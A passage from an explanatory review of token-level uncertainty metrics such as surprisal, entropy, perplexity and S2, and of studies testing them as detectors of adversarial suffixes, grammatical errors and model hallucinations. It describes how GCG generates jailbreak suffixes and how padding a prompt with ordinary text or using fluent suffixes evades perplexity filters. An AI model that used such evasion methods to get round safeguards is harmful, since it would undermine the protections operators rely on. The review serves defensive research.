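# Validating token-level uncertainty metrics across models and domains

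## What token-level uncertainty metrics measure

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, often a word or part of a word. Token-level uncertainty metrics give each token in a text a number for how unlikely the model predicted it to be, how uncertain the model's prediction was just before it, or some combination of the two. Computing them takes a single pass of the model over the text, with no labelled examples or extra training.

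Much of the AI safety interest in token-level uncertainty metrics comes from attacks on chatbots. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If the model also assigns the string a low probability, that low probability might reveal the attack. Researchers have also proposed using the metrics to detect confusing text, meaning text that disrupts the model's processing, and errors in the model's own output. A metric could work well for one of these uses and be useless for another.

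The model that computes the metric, called the scoring model, may differ from the model that needs protection. For example, a small open model such as GPT-2 can score prompts before they reach a large commercial model. The metric then describes GPT-2's predictions, and its relevance to the larger model is an assumption.

### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

At every position in a text, a language model produces one raw number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary V. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

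p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

The next-token distribution depends on all the preceding tokens, so the same token can be nearly certain in one place and very unlikely in another.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token x that actually occurred:

I(x) = −log p(x)

Surprisal computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and a token with probability 0.0001 has 9.21.

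Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects at a position before the token appears, averaged over the whole vocabulary with the model's own probabilities as weights:

H = Σ_v p(v) · (−log p(v))

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one token and reaches its maximum, log|V|, when all |V| tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so its entropy can't exceed about 10.82 nats. Entropy at a given position is the same whichever token appears there, while surprisal depends on the token.

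Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over a text or a window of it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The main reason for looking at tokens individually is that averaging can hide a short stretch of unusual text within a long ordinary passage. For example, adding ten tokens with a surprisal of 9 to 500 tokens with a surprisal of 3 raises the perplexity only from 20 to 23.

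*LogitScope* (Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca, 2026) presents an open-source tool for computing token-level uncertainty metrics. It compares a small model's results on the preamble of the United States Declaration of Independence with its results on the same words in reverse order. Reversing the words raised mean entropy from 1.70 to 6.33 and perplexity from 11.75 to 1,833.76, and lowered the average token probability from 0.55 to 0.09. None of these metrics measures truth, intent or harm. The paper also warns that a model can be confidently wrong, and that high entropy may reflect real ambiguity in the text, where several continuations would be fine.

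### From a score to a detector

A score becomes a detector when it is combined with a rule for acting on it, usually a threshold. With a threshold, the detector flags every token, window or prompt that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of target items, such as attacks, that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

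*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses token probabilities to tell machine-written passages from human ones. The paper reports that the method flagged 80% of passages by ChatGPT and 1% of passages by people. How much a 1% false-positive rate matters depends on traffic, since a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag ten thousand of them. The score can also be used without a threshold. *FIBER* (2026) keeps it continuous and combines it with evidence from other detectors.

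Papers often summarise a score by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true against false positive rates as the threshold moves. In *Min-K%++*, which presents a method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) interpret AUROC as the probability that a random target item scores higher than a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't determine which threshold to use, and a score with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the very low false positive rates that a deployed filter needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report true positive rates at low false positive rates.

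Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, tokens to which it assigns a probability of 0.2 occur about a fifth of the time. A detector can rank items well even if the underlying model is badly calibrated, but calibration matters when someone attaches a fixed meaning to a score, such as "zero is normal".

### S2, or surprise relative to expectation

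Low probability alone is a poor sign that something is wrong. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2025), in *Oddballness*, make the point with the card game bridge, where every deal has a probability of about 1 in 5.36 × 10²⁸ and yet nobody gasps when the dealer hands out the cards. Their linguistic version sets the gap in "I was born in …, a small village" against the gap in "New … City". Any village name is improbable, simply because there are so many villages. Any word other than "York" is improbable in a different and more telling way. (They have in mind a model that reads the words on both sides of the gap, but a model that reads from left to right faces the same contrast.)

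One way to capture the difference is to subtract what the model expected from what it got. S2, short for "surprise-surprise", does this. It comes from *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety. Sandy Fraser wrote the post as a course project in collaboration with the language model Claude, and Fraser (2025), in *Sparky*, supplies a tool that draws the metric under each line of a text. The definition is:

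S2 = (I(x) − H) / log|V|

In the post's interpretation, negative values indicate predictable text, values near 0 normal text, and values near 1 surprising or confusing tokens. The post gives a theoretical minimum of −1 and no maximum, though values above 1 were rare in practice.

The post presents these readings as hypotheses. It lists validation across different models and contexts as future work, including a test of whether values near 1 indicate confusing tokens. The suffix tokens in its plots centre on about 0.5, so values near 1 are more extreme than those of a typical attack. The lower end of the scale also needs a small correction, because S2 cannot reach −1. Entropy reaches log|V| only when all tokens are equally likely, and in that case every token's surprisal equals the entropy and S2 is 0. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the lowest possible value is about −0.72.

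Subtracting entropy from surprisal predates S2. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a paper on how models should choose words when they generate text, plotted this difference for human writing and found the distributions centred near zero. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) defines a token as typical if its surprisal lies within a small distance of the entropy, above or below. Under this rule, a token can be atypical because it is too predictable or too surprising, whereas a detector built on S2 looks only for tokens that are too surprising.

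### Why S2 averages zero, and when it stops doing so

Suppose that the model itself draws the next token, so that each token v comes up with probability p(v). The average surprisal is then each token's surprisal times its probability, summed over the vocabulary:

E[I] = Σ_v p(v) · (−log p(v)) = H

The average of I is the entropy H by definition, so the average of I − H is zero. Dividing by the constant log|V| leaves it at zero. The argument doesn't depend on the context, so it holds at every position and after any preceding text.

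That makes zero a natural reference point, but an average of zero does not mean that most tokens score zero. Suppose the model gives 0.98 to one token and spreads the remaining 0.02 evenly over a hundred others. The entropy is 0.19 nats. In 98 draws out of 100, the likely token appears and S2 is about −0.02. In the other two, one of the hundred appears and S2 is 0.77. The average is zero, but sampling from a peaked distribution like this one still produces some high scores without any attack, confusion or error.

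A mean S2 of zero also doesn't show that a text is sensible. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of generated words rises as a model writes more, whereas it would stay steady in a perfectly calibrated model. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds the same rise in newer models. If the model samples from its own unmodified distribution, surprisal rises along with entropy, so the mean of S2 stays at zero.

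The argument above assumes that the system draws freely from its full distribution, but many systems cut off unlikely tokens or lower the temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the likeliest ones. At the extreme, a system that always picks the most probable token can never produce a positive S2, because the smallest surprisal in a distribution cannot exceed the average. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao and colleagues compute a score with the same ingredients but the opposite sign, so that higher means more probable than expected. They find that machine-written passages typically score around 3 and human ones close to 0. Free draws scored by the model that produced them should average about zero, so the machine-written passages probably came from something narrower than the full distribution.

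Human writing is the case that matters most for a prompt filter, and there the zero needs an extra assumption. Let q be the frequencies with which people actually continue a given text. The average of surprisal minus entropy becomes

H(q) + KL(q‖p) − H(p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the human continuations, H(p) is the entropy of the model's distribution, and KL(q‖p) is the extra surprisal that the model incurs because its probabilities differ from the human frequencies. The KL term is never negative. If p equals q the whole expression is zero. If the model is more certain than people's behaviour warrants, it tends to be positive, and perfectly ordinary writing drifts up the S2 scale.

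*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* gives reason to expect such drift in chat models. The paper compares base and instruction-tuned versions of the Qwen2.5 models and finds that tuning lowers entropy while raising log loss, the mean surprisal on human text. Both changes push scores for harmless text higher. However, the paper measures entropy on the models' own generations, so the gap it reports is not exactly the mean of S2 on a human prompt.

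The Declaration of Independence shows another limit of subtracting entropy from surprisal. By Ahmed and colleagues' formula, the logarithm of perplexity is the mean surprisal, which is 2.46 nats for the original text and 7.51 for the reversed text. Subtracting the mean entropies and dividing by 10.82, which assumes GPT-2's vocabulary, gives a mean S2 of about 0.07 for the original and 0.11 for the reversal. Perplexity differs by a factor of more than 150, but mean S2 hardly differs because the scrambled context raises the model's entropy nearly as much as the surprisal. This is rough arithmetic on one passage, but the mechanism is general. S2 responds much more to out-of-place tokens where the model was confident than to text that is disordered throughout.

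### Three things that "normalised surprisal" can mean

Authors use "normalised" for several different operations, and a threshold for one is meaningless for another.

Dividing a token's surprisal by log|V| expresses it as a fraction of the surprisal it would have under a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For a single scoring model, this keeps tokens in the same order, and every detector built on the rescaled value has an equivalent built on raw surprisal. The division matters only when comparing models with vocabularies of different sizes.

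Subtracting entropy changes the ranking of tokens because it removes a different amount at each position. S2 both subtracts entropy and divides by log|V|.

Division by the standard deviation goes a step further. The standard deviation σ measures how widely surprisal varies across the vocabulary at that position, under the model's own probabilities:

σ² = Σ_v p(v) · (−log p(v) − H)²

The z-score (I − H) / σ is the number of standard deviations by which a token's surprisal, I, exceeds its expected value, H. Min-K%++ reverses the sign and averages the scores of the lowest-scoring tokens in a text. Fast-DetectGPT instead sums the log probabilities across a passage, then standardises the total to give one score per passage.

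Three invented tokens, scored with GPT-2's vocabulary, show how far subtraction of entropy can move a score:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Entropy | Surprisal / log\|V\| | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected word | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Village name | 0.002 | 6.21 | 5.00 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Misplaced word | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The village name's rescaled surprisal is more than halfway up the scale, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Its S2 score is only 0.11, close to the ordinary range, while the misplaced word scores almost the same on both metrics.

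The table has no column for the z-score because entropy does not determine σ. An entropy of 0.50 could come from a model that splits its probability 80 to 20 between two candidates, or from one that gives 0.94 to one token and spreads the rest over 95 others. The misplaced word scores 0.80 on S2 in both cases, but it lies about 15 standard deviations above expectation in the first case and about 5 in the second. One argument for the z-score is that the scattered distribution already allowed for rare tokens, so one more is less remarkable. An argument for S2 is that σ can become tiny when the plausible candidates are almost equally likely, and dividing by a tiny σ inflates small differences.

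Some evidence suggests that these choices matter. Zhang and colleagues tested the components of their score separately on WikiMIA, a benchmark for detecting whether a model, here LLaMA-13B, saw a given Wikipedia text in training. Raw log probability reached an AUROC of 68.0%. Subtracting its mean, which gives S2's numerator with the sign reversed, raised this to 77.3%. Dividing by the standard deviation alone gave 75.0%, and doing both gave 84.8%. For detecting machine-written text, Bao and colleagues found that mean entropy alone did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.50, and mean log probability reached 0.87, but their standardised combination of the two reached 0.99.

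These figures are for detecting training data and machine-written text, so they should not be applied to attacks. The training-data results are also fragile. On a harder benchmark, which draws the training and non-training texts from the same dataset, the average AUROC of Min-K%++ fell to between 52% and 59%, depending on model size. Still, the results show that the way a score combines surprisal and entropy can make a large difference.

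Other researchers use both quantities without subtracting one from the other. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens*, call a token "surprising" only when the entropy at its position and its own probability are both low. Under the entropy limit of 2 nats that they use in one illustration, the misplaced word could qualify, but the village name could not, however low its probability. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, standardise the entropies of a user's tokens against those of the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model. They therefore compare tokens with another text, whereas Min-K%++ compares them with the rest of the vocabulary. They call this step calibration, by which they mean setting a detector's baseline,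 not checking whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

These scores are well defined, and anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute them, but a high score doesn't identify its cause. A token that scores 0.80 may belong to an adversarial suffix, or it may be a typing error, an unusual surname, part of a phrase from a language the scoring model barely knows, or one of the rare draws found even in the model's own output. If a system responds to a high score with a refusal, it may turn away someone who asked for something harmless. A block may cut off a whole conversation, and an alert takes up the attention of whoever has to read it. What evidence about a metric, from which models and kinds of text, would justify letting a high score trigger any of these actions?

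## The case that token probabilities mark adversarial and mistaken text

These metrics could detect adversarial suffixes because of how attackers produce them. A search algorithm chooses the tokens for their effect on the target model, and in its basic form it is not rewarded for producing readable text. Language models learn to give high probability to the kind of text that people write, in which the words make sense together. The suffix should therefore be improbable under almost any competent language model, including one far smaller than the target.

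A related argument is that high entropy can mark a model's own mistakes. A model that has learned the answer to a question puts most of its probability on a few next tokens, so entropy is low, but a model that hasn't learned it tends to spread probability over more tokens, which raises entropy.

The metrics also have practical advantages over a detector trained on examples of attacks. Because they need no labelled attacks, they could in principle catch a new one as soon as it appears. Their units have a fixed meaning, since each extra nat of surprisal means the model gave the token a probability about 2.7 times lower. They also take little computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks hidden in material such as retrieved emails, notes that a perplexity filter may add no computation, because the model computes the probabilities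 anyway. That holds when the protected model scores its own input. A separate scoring model needs its own pass, though a small one can run on an ordinary processor.

### Perplexity over whole prompts

In an early test of the idea, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of adversarial and harmless prompts. They generated most of the attacks with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm published earlier that year by Zou and colleagues. GCG starts from a placeholder suffix of 20 exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the target model more likely to comply. Running it against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 67 harmful requests took 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor and produced 1,407 prompts. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written to get around GPT-4's refusals, and about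 175,000 harmless prompts, including reading-comprehension questions, instructions, requests about Python code and the human side of conversations with GPT-4.

Nearly 90% of the prompts with generated suffixes had a perplexity above 1,000, and all of them exceeded 200 except those that still contained the placeholder, a row of exclamation marks. Those scored below 18 because repeated exclamation marks are very easy to predict, even though they look strange to a person.

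Harmless prompts made it hard to set a threshold, because some had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas judged each threshold by its F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and gives more weight to the first. The score was 83.3% at a threshold of 400 and 87.2% at 1,000.

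They then trained a classifier on perplexity and the number of tokens in the prompt, which raised the F2 score to 94.2%. Length helps because suffix attacks contain a complete request plus a suffix, whereas many of the harmless prompts with huge perplexities were only a few words long. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 generated attacks in the test set. Calculations from the published scores suggest that the threshold of 400 flagged roughly 250 of about 26,000 harmless test prompts, or 1%, while the classifier flagged about one prompt. About four in ten of the threshold's flags would therefore have been false alarms.

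Alon and Kamfonas report that the classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks in the test set. This follows from the argument for perplexity, because a human-written jailbreak works through its meaning, for example by setting up a role-play, and its words are as predictable as those of any other prompt.

The study's classifier was also trained on labelled attacks, which gives up one of the advantages claimed for the metrics. The labels were based on how each prompt was made, regardless of its effect on any model. The study therefore shows that GPT-2's perplexity, together with length, can recognise the output of GCG in its default configuration.

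### How a long prompt dilutes a suffix

When Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length on logarithmic scales, the generated attacks fell along a downward-sloping line: longer prompts had lower perplexity. The LessWrong post that introduced S2 reproduces and explains this pattern.

The replication used GPT-2 on three harmless datasets and two attack datasets, with 2,000 samples in place of the full harmless sets. The human-written jailbreaks came from the same collection as before, and their perplexities matched the original values with a relative error of 0.2%. The generated attacks came from eight public GCG datasets, and prompts of up to 60 tokens gave results very similar to the original ones. These datasets also contained much longer prompts, some of almost 2,000 tokens. As length approached 1,000 tokens, prompts with a generated suffix became increasingly hard to tell from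 prompts with only the exclamation marks.

The explanation lies in the averaging that lets a long passage hide a short strange one. Suppose that a request r has t_r tokens and a suffix s has t_s tokens, and that the request doesn't much affect how surprising the suffix is. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then

PPL = exp( (t_r · log PPL_r + t_s · log PPL_s) / (t_r + t_s) )

Take a suffix of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 and put it after requests of different lengths, each with a perplexity of 30:

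| Tokens in the request | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 387 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 200 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 33 |

The suffix is equally improbable in every row. After a request of 20 tokens, it makes up half of the tokens in the average, but after a request of 1,000 tokens it makes up only about 2%, so the prompt is barely distinguishable from the request alone. The post tested this account by drawing random values for the four quantities in the formula and plotting the results over the real data, which they matched closely. The account assumes that the request does not affect the suffix's probabilities. The post acknowledges that this is a large assumption, but the fit suggests that it causes little error here.

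The classifier learned a relation between length and perplexity that comes partly from the arithmetic of joining short requests to suffixes of a certain length. An attacker could move a prompt out of the region it associates with attacks by adding a few hundred words of ordinary text. To find the suffix in a long prompt, a defender has to examine smaller pieces of it.

### Finding the run of improbable tokens

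One option is the filter described in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which splits a prompt into contiguous windows and flags the prompt if any window has high perplexity. In the example above, a ten-token window entirely inside the suffix would have a perplexity of around 5,000, regardless of the request's length. But a window that spans the boundary still mixes suffix tokens with ordinary ones, and a harmless name or formula is more likely to trigger the filter when windows are short.

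The S2 post looks at individual tokens and reports that surprisal tends to rise and fall with entropy in normal text, whereas tokens in an adversarial suffix have very high surprisal even where the model's entropy is low. Its box plots are encouraging for S2, because suffix tokens often score between 0.5 and 1, but they cover only GPT-2. They also compare ranges of scores without giving the share of attacks a threshold would catch or the share of harmless tokens it would flag.

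A rule that judges tokens one at a time can also mislabel them, because ordinary text contains isolated improbable tokens and a generated suffix contains some predictable ones. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems by letting neighbouring tokens influence each other's labels.

Their method treats each token as coming from one of two sources. The first is ordinary language, for which they use the scoring model's own probabilities. The second is an attacker who picks uniformly at random from the N printable tokens in the vocabulary, so that every token has a surprisal of log N. Each token gets a label c, which is 0 for ordinary and 1 for adversarial, and the algorithm chooses the set of labels that minimises

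Σ [ (1 − c_i) · I(x_i) + c_i · log N ] + λ · Σ |c_{i+1} − c_i| + μ · Σ c_i

The first sum adds up each token's surprisal under the source its label assigns. The second adds λ every time the label changes from one token to the next, which discourages scattered flags. The third, μ, raises or lowers the overall penalty for adversarial labels.

As an invented example, suppose log N is 10.8, close to its maximum for GPT-2, and λ and μ are 20 and −1, the defaults Hu and colleagues use. Labelling a token as adversarial replaces its surprisal with a penalty of 9.8 nats, and each change of label adds a penalty of 20. Flagging a single rare word with a surprisal of 16 in the middle of a sentence would lower the total by 6.2 but add 40 for two changes of label, so the algorithm does not flag it. Flagging a 20-token suffix with an average surprisal of 12 lowers the total by 44 and adds only 20, because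 the suffix runs to the end of the prompt and needs one change of label. The algorithm therefore flags the whole suffix, including any predictable tokens within it. It would not flag a nine-token suffix with the same average surprisal, because the reduction would be only 19.8.

This approach gives surprisal a firmer basis than the intuition that attacks look odd. A token's surprisal minus log N is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the random attacker explains the token than the language model does. If attackers chose tokens uniformly and harmless users wrote exactly as the model predicts, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test on a given stretch of tokens could catch more attacks at the same false positive rate than one based on this ratio. Entropy doesn't appear in the ratio, so the case for subtracting it, as S2 does, has to rest on how real users and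 attackers depart from these two assumptions.

Hu and colleagues give a second version of the method that assigns each token a probability of being adversarial. Both versions take time proportional to the length of the prompt and exclude the surprisal of the first token, which tends to be high simply because nothing comes before it.

The researchers generated 107 suffixes with GCG and attached them to plain-English requests. The harmless class consisted of plain-English requests without suffixes. Using the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, both versions separated the two classes without error. When locating the suffixes with the default values, the first version flagged 98% of the adversarial tokens, and 89% of the tokens it flagged were adversarial. The overlap between flagged and adversarial tokens (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) was 88%. After the researchers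 chose λ and μ separately for each scoring model, the overlap rose to 95% for the same GPT-2 and to more than 99% for four Llama 2 models.

These are the best results in this part of the literature, but the test was easy. The harmless examples had none of the code, mathematics, misspellings and foreign words that caused false alarms for Alon and Kamfonas. Even for prompts like the ones tested, zero false alarms in 107 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. Hu and colleagues also chose λ and μ from a grid of 861 combinations to maximise the overlap score, and they describe no separate set of tuning prompts, so the tuned figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They acknowledge that the method assumes adversarial text has high perplexity and comes in unbroken runs.

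Alshaalan and Rodrigues relax the first assumption but keep the second. They look for a sustained upward drift in entropy and let isolated spikes reset their detector, because some newer attacks produce fluent suffixes with the same perplexity as harmless prompts.

### Mistakes in human writing

The same reasoning applies to text in which nobody is attacking anything. Graliński and colleagues, whose village and "New … City" examples introduced the difference between rare and odd tokens, propose a score named oddballness. In its simplest form it is

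oddballness(x) = Σ_v max(0, p(v) − p(x))

Oddballness is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary that was likelier than the one that occurred, of the difference between their probabilities. If a thousand village names are equally likely and nothing else is possible, each has a probability of 0.001 and an oddballness of 0, because no token was likelier. If the model gives "York" a probability of 0.98 and another word 0.0001, that other word has an oddballness of about 0.98. The score always lies between 0 and 1, and the most probable token scores 0.

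Graliński and colleagues tested the oddballness score on grammatical error detection, the task of marking incorrect words in a text. Flagging tokens with high oddballness worked better than flagging tokens with low probability. They claim this only for systems trained without labelled examples.

This supports S2's central idea with a different score, since oddballness also measures a token relative to the model's alternatives. The two scores differ when a single alternative holds nearly all the probability. Oddballness is then almost the same for a token with a probability of one in ten thousand as for one with a probability of one in a billion, while their surprisals differ by 11.5 nats. This may not matter for grammar, because both tokens are probably errors. But a method that adds up evidence across a run of tokens, like that of Hu and colleagues, would lose information by using oddballness.

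### Mistakes in a model's own answers

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument about entropy to hallucinations (fluent answers that are factually wrong). Its Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) needs only the entropies a model produces while writing a single answer.

The method first needs a reference distribution. A judge, which can be a person or another language model, marks a sample of the model's answers as right or wrong. The researchers pool the entropies of every token in the correct answers, and the reference curve F₀(z) gives the share of those tokens with an entropy of z or less. For a new answer they take the mean entropy, h̄, and the highest entropy, h_max, look both up on the curve and combine them:

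CES = √( F₀(h̄) · F₀(h_max) )

If 80% of the reference tokens have an entropy at or below the answer's mean, and 98% at or below its maximum, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or about 0.89. Higher scores suggest a hallucination. The score includes the maximum because a wrong date in a long and otherwise routine answer may raise the entropy at one position and, like the diluted suffix, hardly change the mean.

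A second version skips the judge and builds the curve from all the answers, right and wrong. Villani and colleagues argue that this is justified when hallucinations are rare.

They tested both versions on ten models and eight question-answering datasets. Six were open models from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generations. The questions ranged from trivia to biomedicine and school mathematics. For nearly all of the 80 model-dataset pairs, the researchers collected about 500 answers of at most 128 or 256 tokens and used language models to judge them.

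The difference between the entropy distributions for correct and incorrect answers was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 pairs. After the researchers removed any difference in the mean, the shapes of the distributions still differed in all 80. But the differences were small. The largest gap between the two cumulative curves was typically 10 percentage points.

As a detector, CES had a median AUROC of 0.653, with individual pairs ranging from 0.50 (chance) to 0.79. CES compares most favourably with methods that ask the model the same question ten times and measure how much the answers disagree. One such family, kernel language entropy, had medians of 0.647 to 0.651, so CES matched it with one pass instead of ten. This is good evidence that one pass contains much of the signal available from several, though detectors trained on labelled examples can extract more.

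CES did only slightly better than simpler scores. Mean entropy alone reached a median AUROC of 0.652, just 0.001 lower. This is partly because CES passes the mean entropy through a rising curve, which can't change the order of the answers, and AUROC depends only on order. The curve can therefore affect the result only through the weight it gives to the maximum, which varies little between answers. In an answer of 20 independent tokens, the highest entropy lies on average at about the 95th percentile of the reference curve. This also explains why the two versions gave nearly identical results, since wrong answers are too similar to right ones to shift the curve much when mixed in.

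Perplexity also has a median of 0.652 in the paper, but that may not be an independent comparison. The results for perplexity and mean entropy agree to three decimal places in all 80 pairs. Perplexity is calculated from surprisal, not entropy, so such close agreement is very unlikely. Most likely, both columns contain mean entropy in different forms. If so, the study doesn't show whether CES improves on surprisal.

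Villani and colleagues also prove that error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that, for a correct answer of a given length, the token entropies are independent draws from one distribution. They checked this by measuring the correlation between each token's entropy and the next one's. The median correlation was only 0.06, and they conclude that the assumption holds approximately. However, about 80% of the answers fell within the range expected from independent draws, compared with the roughly 95% that true independence would produce. The check also can't detect differences between whole answers, such as those that arise because some questions are harder than others.

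Even if the assumption held exactly, the guarantee would be weak for answers of the length they studied. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 100-token answer and a threshold half a nat above the average entropy of correct answers, the bound on the false positive rate is 63%. A 5% bound would require an answer of about 650 tokens. The real rate may be far lower, but the experiments have to establish that.

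The paper's most ambitious claim is that CES can be compared across models and tasks without recalibrating the threshold. That would be valuable, because raw entropies can't be compared this way. For the OpenAI models, the researchers could see the probabilities of only the top 20 candidates at each position, which caps entropy at 3 nats, while the cap for an open model is above 10.

The experiments don't test the claim. The researchers fitted a separate reference curve for each of the 80 pairs, using the same answers they then scored. This probably inflated the results very little, because the AUROC depends little on the curve. A larger problem is that every AUROC compares answers within one pair. The main comparison never applies a curve from one model or dataset to another, or fixes a single threshold and checks how many correct answers it flags in each pair.

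A single threshold also may not behave consistently. The curve describes the entropies of single tokens, but CES uses it to place the mean and maximum entropy of a whole answer. Where those fall for a typical correct answer depends on how skewed the model's entropies are and how long its answers are, so a cut-off of 0.9 might flag few correct answers from one model and many from another. Using CES with a new model or a new kind of question would therefore probably require a fresh sample of answers for the curve and a labelled sample to set the threshold.

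## The case that they measure something else

A high score is weak evidence of an attack or a mistake if high scores often have other causes. A low score may also be weak evidence of safety, because a model can put nearly all its probability on a false answer.

### Improbable but fine, probable but false

A doctor's note may correctly name a drug that few patients take, but a model gives the name a low probability if it was rare in the training data.

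Some tokens are improbable because many others would fit just as well. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert and the model divides its probability equally among N good answers, each has a surprisal of log N, or 3.0 nats when N is 20.

An ambiguous request can have the same effect. If a user asks "When was that building constructed?" without having mentioned a building, a model may spread its probability over the dates of many buildings. Any date it gives will then have high surprisal because the question is ambiguous.

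Conversely, a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose a model has learned from its training text to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98. The surprisal is 0.02 nats, as low as for many correct answers, and the entropy at that position is also low.

Subtracting entropy, as S2 does, solves only part of the problem. In the desert example, surprisal and entropy are both 3.0 nats, so S2 is 0 and doesn't flag the token. But S2 is also 0 when a model that hasn't learned a date guesses among 20 equally likely wrong ones, and "Sydney" scores slightly below 0. On a model's own answers, S2 cancels the uncertainty that was supposed to reveal the mistake, though it may still work on text that someone else wrote.

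### Rarity and oddity inside BERT

*How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows how rarity and several kinds of oddity can end up in one number. The study used the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each of which has 12 layers and represents a token at every layer as a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers ran 1,000 ordinary English sentences through each model and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors at each layer. Their "surprisal" is the negative logarithm of a new vector's density under that distribution. It measures how far a token's internal representation lies from the usual range, so it differs from the surprisal of a predicted token.

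In the lower layers, this score was closely related to word frequency, with rare tokens scoring high. The relation weakened towards the upper layers. At the last layer, a small correlation remained in BERT and RoBERTa but not in XLNet.

Li and colleagues then tested three types of anomaly, using 12 sets of sentence pairs:

- Errors of word form, such as "The cats won't eating the food".
- Clashes of meaning, such as a plane that "laughed on the runway".
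- Violations of common sense, such as a customer serving a waitress.

In RoBERTa, errors of word form raised the score starting at layers 3 and 4, while most clashes of meaning raised it only from layer 9 onward. Violations of common sense didn't raise it at any layer. In BERT and XLNet, only errors of word form raised the score.

The researchers also checked whether the models' ordinary output probabilities favoured the correct word. One set of pairs included the sentence "Corey's hamster explored a nearby backpack and filled it with sawdust". When the wrong verb clashed in meaning, as "entertained" does in place of "explored", BERT and RoBERTa preferred the correct verb in every pair. When the wrong verb described something physically impossible, such as the hamster having "lifted" the backpack, none of the three models did better than chance. Li and colleagues point out that the psychologists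 who wrote these sentences made the correct versions unexpected too. The set had at most 30 pairs, and a current model would probably do better. Still, the result illustrates the problem, because the models gave low probabilities to both unusual and impossible events.

### One question in three versions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, designed an experiment to separate these causes in models' answers. They took questions with several correct answers and wrote three versions of each. The first has a single correct answer, so any uncertainty should come from gaps in what the model has learned. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third is the first with a necessary detail removed, so nobody can answer it without asking what it refers to.

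GPT-5 wrote the versions, and graduate students checked and edited them. The students edited more than a third of the ambiguous questions, because GPT-5 tended to remove too much or too little. Of 592 original questions, 539 yielded a complete triplet. Because the subject stays the same across versions, a change in a score is easier to attribute to the source of uncertainty.

Five models answered the questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of a sample. For ambiguous questions, it counted a request for clarification as correct and any definite answer as wrong.

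The researchers compared 16 uncertainty methods. Some use only token probabilities, and others sample several answers and measure how much they agree. Hybrids use both, and one method asks the model to state its confidence. The measure of success was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, one discards answers in order from most to least uncertain, up to 75% of them, and plots the accuracy of the rest. With A standing for the area under that plot,

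PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A PRR of 0 means that the score works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means that it ranks them perfectly. The table gives averages over the five models for six of the methods:

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
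| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Mean token entropy × disagreement | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
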